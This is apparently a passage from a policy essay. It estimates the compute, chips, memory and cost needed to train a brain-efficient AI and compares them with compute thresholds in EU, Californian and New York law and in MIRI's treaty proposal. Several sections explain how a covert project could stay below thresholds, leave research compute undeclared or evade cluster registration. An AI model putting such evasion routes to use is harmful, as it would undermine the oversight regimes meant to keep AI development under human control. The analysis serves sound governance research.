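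### A different kind of method

Byrnes thinks none of these rates applies to the most dangerous possibility, a brain-like learning algorithm. He expects human-level AI to come from such an algorithm, and *Foom & Doom 1* calls the familiar curves relating compute to performance "just irrelevant" to it. LSTMs and Transformers already follow different curves, and he sees no reason for a much more different algorithm to follow either. He guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to make it superhuman.

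One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies. But he mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented long before they did, and argues that the human cortex proves that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. The cortex is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that a few researchers could perfect it in 30 person-years.

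The history of the Transformer also weakens the claim that past trends don't apply to a new method. The Transformer was a new kind of network, and it is the largest single item in the measured progress. Its advantage over the old kind grew with the size of the training run, so it most helped the developers with the most compute. A brain-like algorithm might behave differently, but the best-documented change of method is not evidence that such changes favour small clusters. Large advances also don't always require a new kind of network. Reasoning models are still Transformers, yet on some benchmarks they brought as big a gain as the Transformer had, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

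Byrnes, by contrast, sees few large gains in the same history apart from the Transformer and better data, and concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do. If that is right, a brain-like algorithm would improve very fast once someone found it. But language models would also already be near their limit, and training one to the abilities that now take 10^26 FLOP may never take as little as 10^24. The argument from the brain would then depend entirely on someone discovering a brain-like algorithm, and no trend can show when that would happen.

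Kaplan's account suggests the opposite, since it is hard to see how gains of 30% a year could have accounted for most of the progress of the past few years. The two views are compatible only if most of the recent gains came from data and reinforcement learning. In that case, a project trying to repeat those gains would need the algorithm as well as good training material and well-designed practice tasks, which are harder to work out from a published paper.

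## The hardware a run of 10^24 operations would need

A project that obtained a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's would still need chips to run it on. The number depends mainly on how long the project can wait. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP every second, so

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

That is about 690,000 hours, or 79 years, of work for one chip. If the work divides cleanly, a project can share it among as many chips as it can get:

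| H100s | Time to train | Rent per month | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 years | $17,000 | $200,000–280,000 | 11 kW |
| 16 | 5 years | $34,000 | $400,000–560,000 | 22 kW |
| 64 | 15 months | $140,000 | $1.6–2.2 million | 90 kW |
| 256 | 113 days | $550,000 | $6.4–9 million | 360 kW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | $2.2 million | $25–35 million | 1.4 MW |

At the price of $2.95 an hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the total rent is about $2 million in every row, because the number of chip-hours is the same. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which would make the total $4.1 million. Barnett's figure of about a million dollars was too low for 2023. The price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 an hour in the second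 half of that year, which implies a total of $4.6 million. The index fell to $2.79 by July 2025 and has hardly changed since.

A newcomer with the money might still have trouble finding chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in early 2026 cloud companies had no H100s left to rent without a long contract, and that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months.

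The purchase prices assume $25,000 to $35,000 per H100, the range in Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), and exclude the servers that hold the chips. Buying a chip at $30,000 costs as much as renting one for 14 months. A project with 64 chips would therefore pay about the same to buy or rent them, while one with eight would save most of the $2 million in rent by buying.

The table's power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The version of the H100 that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can double that. The slower PCIe version draws 350 watts, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe rental price per hour* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips would use as much power as nine American homes, and a thousand chips as much as 1,100 homes. The whole run would use about a million kilowatt-hours of electricity,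 which would cost $100,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Slow runs, failed runs and the range of the estimate

The slowest runs make little sense while methods keep improving. Suppose a project owns eight H100s, and the compute needed falls threefold a year, which is the low end of most published estimates. A run started now would take ten years. If the project instead waits 26 months and then adopts the latest method, training takes only 11 months, and the project finishes about three years from now. At that rate of progress, any run that would take more than 11 months is worth delaying. But if an international agreement stopped research on better methods, waiting would gain nothing, and a patient project might accept a run of five or ten years.

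These figures are for one successful run. A project that failed five times at full scale before succeeding would pay about $12 million to rent a thousand chips for six months. That is still cheap compared with what large developers spend, though the $12 million excludes salaries and research.

Uncertainty about the brain's speed matters much more. At 10^22 FLOP, one server with eight H100s could finish in 36 days for about $20,000 in rent, which a well-funded hobbyist could afford. At 10^26 FLOP, a thousand H100s would need eight years and cost $205 million, which a large company or a government could afford.

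### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

Here is how the H100 compares with a newer data-centre chip, the B200, and with two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 of 2022 and the RTX 5090 of 2025:

| | H100 | B200 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 1.05 × 10^14 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Data read from memory per second | 3,350 GB | 8,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1,800 GB |
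| Time for 10^24 FLOP on one chip | 79 years | 35 years | 950 years | 750 years |

The speeds for the gaming cards would at least double if they included the cards' special circuits for multiplying matrices, as the speeds for the data-centre chips do.

The B200 is faster than the H100 but currently costs more to rent for the same amount of computation. At the EconoTimes price of $9.52 an hour, renting B200s for the run would cost $2.9 million. A small project would therefore do better with older chips, which are also more widely spread around the world.

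Matching a thousand H100s would take about 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, or perhaps half as many if the software used their matrix circuits well. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites sales of about 130,000 of these cards by early 2023, mostly to individuals. But they lack the fast direct links that join H100s within a server, so they would spend much more of their time waiting for data from one another. This makes them more plausible for *running* a trained system than for training one from scratch.

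### Does a brain's worth of memory fit?

The only limit considered so far is arithmetic. A chip must also hold the data it is working on in memory, and the brain may be much more demanding in memory than in arithmetic. If each of 10^14 synapses takes one byte, a copy of the brain's wiring fills 100 terabytes, which is the memory of 1,250 H100s.

The engineer who put the brain's speed at 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second ran into the same shortage of memory. Seventeen H100s could do that much arithmetic if they worked at full speed on 8-bit numbers, but at one byte per connection, they could hold only about a fiftieth of the 68 trillion connections in the engineer's estimate. Jacob Cannell likewise expects training to take about a thousand chips because of memory, even though far fewer could do the arithmetic.

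Byrnes estimates that the cortex stores about 10 GB of knowledge. He thinks counting synapses is the wrong way to measure this, so he starts from GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 GB and contains about 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any person has, so a person's knowledge of such things would take about 1 GB. He guesses that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he notes that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also give about 10 GB, and he thinks even that rate sounds high.

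In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of that many books might compress to only 3 GB, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusions, but it matters for the gaming card, because the RTX 4090's memory can hold 10 GB but not 100 GB.

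Byrnes offers two reasons why a brain would use 100 trillion synapses to store so little. First, the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the field of view, whereas a program can learn this once and apply it everywhere. Second, synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

The 2024 update adds a third reason, which weakens Byrnes's case as it applies to training. He now distinguishes the useful knowledge in a brain from the brain's capacity to store knowledge. While a brain is learning, it may keep track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. A finished system can discard the false ones. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it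 than by training a small one.

If that is right, 100 GB may be enough to run an adult mind but far too little to train one. The spare capacity may explain why people can learn from so few words. In that case, a developer who fit the learner into a few chips would lose the data efficiency that made the brain worth imitating. Byrnes lists this among his doubts, and accepts that a human-level system might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

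Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives the brain's capacity as about 10 terabytes, which lies between the other two figures. The choice changes the smallest cluster that could do the job:

| Memory the learner needs | H100s needed to hold it | Time for 10^24 FLOP on that many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 2 | 40 years |
| 10 TB | 125 | 8 months |
| 100 TB | 1,250 | 23 days |

A large memory requirement therefore rules out the smallest clusters, but it hardly affects a project that aims to finish within a month, because such a project would need about a thousand chips anyway. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. It could keep the rest of a 100-terabyte learner on disks, but disks are so much slower that the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

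Memory can also be a limit on very weak hardware. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes objects that a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, and suspects that nobody could fit enough knowledge of the world into that.

### Moving the data

Chips keep most of their data in separate memory and must fetch it before using it. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A synapse stores its own strength and applies it in place, so the brain has no such delay.

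Cannell counts both arithmetic and memory operations. At 10^14 synaptic operations a second for 32 years, a brain performs about 10^23 memory operations. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP and 10^22 memory operations, which is ten times the arithmetic in the central estimate for a human lifetime but a tenth of the memory operations. If each of the brain's memory operations fetched one byte, a thousand H100s would take 11 months to move the data, compared with 29 days for the arithmetic. Partly for this reason, Cannell puts the training compute at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

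Current AI systems avoid the delay of fetching parameters from memory by processing many examples at once, so a chip can apply each parameter it fetches to thousands of words. A single brain-like learner that experiences one moment at a time would use each parameter only once per fetch. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, a commenter making an argument like Cannell's calculates that just running such a learner at human speed would take 100 RTX 4090s, because it would need 10^14 bytes per second of memory bandwidth and each card provides 10^12.

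Byrnes answers that the system only has to read what it knows, not a copy of every synapse. An RTX 4090 could read 10 GB of knowledge a hundred times a second, or 100 GB ten times a second. He also doubts that people consult everything they know whenever they have a thought. Someone may not notice that a painting resembles a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain checked all its memories several times a second, the person wouldn't need the hint.

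The objection in the reply is that compressing the brain's knowledge would increase the computation needed to retrieve it. Similarly, a program can store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network, but it must then run the whole network to work out the colour of a single point. With a larger, more spread-out format, the program can look up that point directly. On this view, the brain uses many synapses to save computation.

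Byrnes tests this by comparing the brain's language areas with GPT-3. He assumes that those areas perform a tenth of 10^14 FLOP/s and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He estimates that training GPT-3 on one token takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so GPT-3 seems to do a tenth of the work. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter, the GPT-3 figure should be about 10^12 FLOP. GPT-3 would then do about a third of the work, which is close to the rough equality that the reply finds.

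Either way, there is no sign that compact storage makes language take much more computation to process. But the comparison can't show that a compact system could also learn language from as few words as a child hears.

### Thirty years of experience in three months

To fit thirty years of experience into three months, a project would have to speed up a single learner 120-fold or merge what many copies learn in parallel.

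Delays between chips limit how far a single learner can speed up. The brain's neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a step in its processing takes at least 5 milliseconds. A computer running 120 times as fast as the brain has about 40 microseconds for each step. A signal takes a few microseconds to travel between servers, so a learner that fits on a few chips might reach that speed. A learner spread over a thousand chips would have time for only a few exchanges per step, and the delay in fetching data from memory would slow it further. Human teachers also could not keep up with a learner at that speed.

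Byrnes illustrates the problem of merging by imagining ten copies of a model at the level of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. The problem is whether a programmer can then merge the copies into a single model that has learned all ten things as well as if it had done them one after another.

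Present neural networks can largely be trained as parallel copies whose learning is merged. Each copy computes an adjustment to the parameters, and the developer applies the average adjustment to all of them. A critic of Byrnes argued that a brain-like algorithm should benefit in the same way, because more evidence improves the adjustments. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so brains learning one moment at a time doesn't show that their algorithm requires it. Byrnes agreed that merging would help, but couldn't say whether it would cut thirty years to fifteen, five, or two.

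Merging what the copies learn works best when there is plenty of data. Language models often learn from a million or more words before each adjustment, which is fine for a model that trains on trillions, but a child's 100 million words would allow only about a hundred adjustments. The developer could adjust the model after fewer words, but then fewer copies could work at once. Going over the same words many times would also allow more adjustments, but would take more compute. Beyond a certain point, extra copies also mostly learn the same things as the others, so adding them shortens the run but increases its total FLOP. It may therefore be hard to learn from so little data while splitting the work among many copies.

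If merging were impossible and a single learner could run at no more than ten times human speed, thirty years of experience would take three years on any hardware. About 25 H100s could do the arithmetic, and adding more would not shorten the run. It would take much longer than the 29-day run but use far fewer chips, so it might fit under a limit on cluster size.

### From training to running

Once the run ends, the same chips are free to run copies of the result. Let R be the compute used for training divided by the compute one copy uses in a year of work, and let T be the number of years the training took. At the same utilisation, the hardware can run

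R ÷ T copies

R is about 20 by Byrnes's figure for people, and several hundred million by Karnofsky's extrapolation from language models. The two ratios lead to very different worlds:

| Training time | Copies if R = 20 | Copies if R = 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | 30 million |
| 1 year | 20 | 300 million |
| 3 months | 80 | 1.2 billion |
| 1 month | 240 | 3.6 billion |

At Karnofsky's ratio, where R is 300 million, whoever can train one system can immediately run as many copies as a country has workers. If each copy runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, training takes about 10^31 FLOP. This is beyond a small project, since it would occupy all the AI chips of late 2025 for 47 years. Cotra's median for a network that gets feedback every half minute is also about 10^31 FLOP. At the human ratio, a small project can train the system but can then run only a few hundred copies.

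Current language models fall between the two. A run of 10^24 FLOP would train a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the run uses as much computation as writing 5.4 trillion tokens. A copy that writes ten tokens a second produces about 320 million a year, which makes R about 17,000. A thousand H100s that trained this model in 29 days could run over 200,000 copies of it, or fewer in practice, because chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it. Those copies would be no more capable than any other language model of that size.

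Byrnes has no firm explanation for why the human ratio is so low. One suggestion, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, is that people don't live long enough to train their brains fully. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10^14 synapses should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take over six million years at ten tokens a second. Byrnes thinks short lifespans are at most part of the answer, because the brain's real capacity seems too small for this explanation, people's skills often stop improving well before old age, and the rule was derived from a very different kind of algorithm. If Shulman is right, though, a developer with more compute could keep training a brain-like system long after the equivalent of age thirty, and it might continue to improve.

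The number of copies also depends on how much computation a finished system needs. A thousand H100s can run about 400 copies if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 4,000 if each needs 10^14, Byrnes's limit. In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was that a human-level system would still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration. If so, the thousand chips could run only one copy. Byrnes considers the forecast at least 3,000 times too high.

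Memory may reduce the number of copies further. Copies of a language model can share the memory that holds their parameters, because those parameters are fixed. But Byrnes expects a human-level system to keep learning while it works, as people do, in which case each copy would need its own memory. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough for 800 copies that need 100 GB each or eight that need 10 terabytes each, but not enough for one that needs 100 terabytes.

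## Where laws and treaty proposals set their thresholds

A project that used 10^24 FLOP to train a system that learns as efficiently as the human brain would stay well below the thresholds at which current laws treat a model as especially risky. Developers who cross those thresholds mostly have to disclose information. Only treaty proposals would ban the training itself, and the strictest of them set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which is also the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute.

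| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Compared with a lifetime's 10^24 | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | A tenth | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force; the figure is a guideline |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 10 times | Notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August |
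| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 100 times | Safety disclosures, incident reports | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 100 times | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | 100 times | Reports to the federal government on training, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| MIRI agreement and related draft treaty | 10^22 | A hundredth | Advance report, approval, monitoring | Proposals |
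| The same, for further training of existing models | 10^23 | A tenth | Ban | Proposals |
| The same, for any training run | 10^24 | Equal | Ban | Proposals |

### Europe's two lines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that a model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

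The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. One of their examples, a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on text from the internet, probably qualifies, while a chess program trained with the same compute does not. At the central estimate, a brain-efficient system with broad abilities would therefore come under European law, but its developer would have few duties beyond paperwork.

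Even those duties apply only to developers who put a model on the EU market. Offering it through an app or a cloud service counts, and so does using it internally to provide a service to others. But a group that trains a system in secret for its own purposes would not be subject to them, however much compute it used.

Under the Act, a model also poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A human-level system trained with 10^24 FLOP would be an obvious candidate if it were on the market and someone had noticed its abilities. The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday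 with a 36-person team*).

The counting rules also favour a developer who has found an efficient method. The total must include all computation that contributes directly to the model's abilities, such as generating private training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes failed experiments, research that leads to better training techniques, and the training of any larger model the new one learns from. In the earlier formula, S + N × L, the total includes L but almost none of S. A company could use 10^27 FLOP to search for a brain-like learning rule and then declare only the 10^24 FLOP used to train the model.

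The EU amended the Act in May 2026, partly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used in later fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models.

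New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. The test for covered developers also changed, from the cost of computing to $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

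The final act has two tiers of duties. The stricter tier applies to "large frontier developers", who must publish a plan for managing risks and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers must disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write further rules.

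A covert project with a thousand H100s would fall far outside both laws, because its training run would use a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold and it would presumably have no revenue. The threshold may even exclude some of the best commercial models, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. This was the only American threshold below the brain's total, and it applied to specialised models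 that can be dangerous while far below human level. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

### The MIRI agreement

The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The halt is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely.

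Developers could train models using up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a larger run, they would first have to submit their code, give inspectors supervised access to their data, and estimate the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and they would approve only training techniques on an official list. The treaty's technical body could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

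The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they could try to prevent major improvements to them.

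These limits on operations would be hard to enforce without a limit on hardware. The agreement therefore requires owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are on servers with fast enough links, or work together on a task. A single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system with 72 chips in one rack, exceeds the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

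Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100 as 16-bit. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the times are 18 days and five years. Either way, a small unregistered cluster could exceed the limit for unmonitored training within weeks, but would need years of continuous training to reach the threshold for the ban.

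The hardware limit also restricts research, most of which the European count leaves out. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, and a covert project would have to fit every experiment and failed attempt into that total. If the search for a learning rule required 10^30 FLOP, it would take about five million years on those chips.

### Why 10^24 and 16 chips

In a companion post, MIRI's team says it would rather limit what an AI can do than how much compute is used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone has tested a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it. Developers can use small training runs to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but these forecasts don't show when dangerous abilities will appear, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

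The team therefore started from existing models, which it considered not yet dangerous enough to justify a ban, and set the threshold far below the training compute of the most advanced ones. The threshold is only slightly below the training compute of some models near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The post compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

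The margin also has to cover progress made before the agreement takes effect, which the team imagined would be one to two years later. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years later would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would match one trained with 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The margin is therefore comfortable under older estimates of progress but might almost disappear under newer ones.

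The lower threshold, 10^22, is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. Models trained at that scale with 2025 methods also appeared harmless.

The post doesn't include the brain among its reasons, so the match between the ban and the brain's lifetime compute seems to be a coincidence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also wants a hard cap on training compute, does compare the two in a footnote to *Close the Gates*. Aguirre (2024) multiplies a brain speed of 10^16 FLOP/s by 30 years to get about 10^25 FLOP. But Aguirre considers 10^25 important mainly because it is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

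MIRI's team calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP won't be enough for superintelligence using methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP won't be enough even if someone secretly develops better ones. The brain's learning efficiency has little bearing on the first bet, because nobody yet has a method that matches it. It matters more for the second, because it suggests that much better methods are possible. The central estimate of lifetime compute is 100 times the 10^22 limit for unmonitored training, but Byrnes's speed of 10^14 FLOP/s implies about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, only six times that limit. Both figures are for human-level ability, and superintelligence might take more.

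The agreement offers less protection against AI that isn't based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Scher and colleagues expect that other approaches would probably need far less computation, and they accept that "the agreement would not be robust to" the success of those approaches. This possibility is close to Byrnes's scenario and is one reason the agreement also restricts research.

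*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and hardware as MIRI's agreement and describes its numbers as best guesses. According to a note, 16 H100-equivalents is twice the amount the book calls clearly safe. Approval is easier to get under the draft treaty. A proposed run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the international agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days, whereas under MIRI's agreement either the American or the Chinese inspectors could block it.

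### Which rules would cover a brain-efficient run

The answer depends on the brain's speed. The table shows the European duties that would apply if the developer sold the system in the EU, and the treaty rules that would apply if governments had adopted one of the two proposals.

| Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Training time on 16 H100s | Rules that would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
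| Below 10^22 | Below 10^13 | Under 18 days | No compute threshold |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 18 days to 6 months | Treaty approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 6 months to 5 years | Treaty approval and monitoring; EU documentation |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 5 to 50 years | Treaty ban; EU documentation |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 50 to 500 years | Treaty ban; EU systemic-risk duties |
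| Above 10^26 | Above 10^17 | Over 500 years | All of the above, plus California and New York |

American state law would therefore apply only at the very top of the range. The EU's systemic-risk duties would apply if the brain's speed were at least ten times Carlsmith's estimate, or if engineers achieved less than a tenth of the brain's efficiency.

The treaty's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the central estimate. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs that much computation in just under 32 years. A training run equivalent to a 20-year upbringing would take 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would still have to refuse the run if it used a new brain-like algorithm, because that algorithm wouldn't be on the list of approved techniques. In this part of the range, the list matters more than the ban, but it works only if the developer reports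 the run or someone discovers it.

The 16-chip limit most constrains runs near 10^24 FLOP or above. Finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days would take 62 times that many chips. But 16 H100s, which a project could legally own, could complete a run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP in less than four months, though the run itself would be illegal without approval. If lifetime compute is below 10^22 FLOP, the owner of a permitted cluster could legally finish a run of that size in under three weeks without reporting it, though developing the algorithm might still be illegal.

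### What lower lines would cost

Lower thresholds cover many more ordinary models, as estimates from 2025 show:

| Line (FLOP) | Models trained with more compute |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 |
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 |
| 10^23 | 201 to 327 |

The count for 10^25 FLOP comes from MIRI's *Summary*, and the count for 10^24 comes from Scher and colleagues. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it. Each tenfold cut in the threshold therefore covers roughly two to six times as many models. The totals have grown since. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens more models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

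The additional models also tend to be smaller and less commercial. The Commission's draft guidelines set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, but the final version raised it to 10^23, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The Commission explained that several of its earlier examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Some very small models still exceed the higher threshold. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on so much text that the training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

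A treaty with a line at 10^22 would require every such developer to wait for inspectors. One commenter on MIRI's post warned that governments might dismiss the proposal as extreme, because its limits are far below anything regulators now consider "frontier" AI. The commenter also suspected that the existing thresholds reflected political convenience more than any analysis of safety. MIRI's team agreed and said the post was meant to supply the safety analysis.

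The limit on clusters raises a similar problem. It is set at 16 H100s, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI. If 1% of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in clusters just above the limit, governments would have to find and register nearly 10,000 sites.

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult. They set their limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce, although they accept that it might have to fall to eight. A limit of eight would cover anyone who owns more than one standard eight-chip server. The largest cluster allowed without registration would then need ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, instead of five.

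A higher limit might be enough for current methods, since a cluster of 64 H100s would still need 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than a century to reach 10^26. The lower limit mainly guards against methods that don't exist yet.

But a fixed limit can't keep the same abilities out of reach for long if methods keep improving. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the largest permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

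### If 10^20 operations were enough

Another commenter on MIRI's post thought superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP to train, or 27 hours on a single H100 at full speed. The commenter argued that nobody could enforce a threshold that low, so a sensible plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one.

At 40% utilisation, one H100 would finish the run in about three days, at a rental cost of around $200. A single RTX 4090 gaming card could do it in five weeks. Preventing this would require governments to monitor what people do on their own computers, the kind of surveillance Barnett warned about.

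The brain doesn't show that such a run is possible, because 10^20 FLOP is a hundredth of the lowest lifetime estimate and a ten-thousandth of the central one. It doesn't rule the run out either, because the inequality C* ≤ 10^24 FLOP sets no minimum. The objection is strongest against a plan that relies on thresholds holding indefinitely. Someone who expects efficient algorithms to remain undiscovered for another ten years could still support a threshold to gain those ten years, as long as the plan includes something useful to do with them.

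The same point applies, less forcefully, to the treaty's own thresholds. The treaty doesn't monitor training below 10^22 FLOP, so if a dangerous system could be trained with that little compute, safety would depend on preventing people from discovering or sharing the necessary algorithm. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would still block anyone who had to use today's less efficient methods.

### Thresholds as a first filter

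*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a more modest case for thresholds, only as a filter that selects models for testing. Large models deserve testing partly because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

A filter of this kind can miss some dangerous models and still be worthwhile. An office with 36 staff can't examine every model, and under current methods the largest training runs are a reasonable place to start. But a system that learned as efficiently as the brain would use too little training compute to be selected for testing. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its abilities, at least if the developer releases it.

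The article also recommends a way to update the thresholds as methods improve. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

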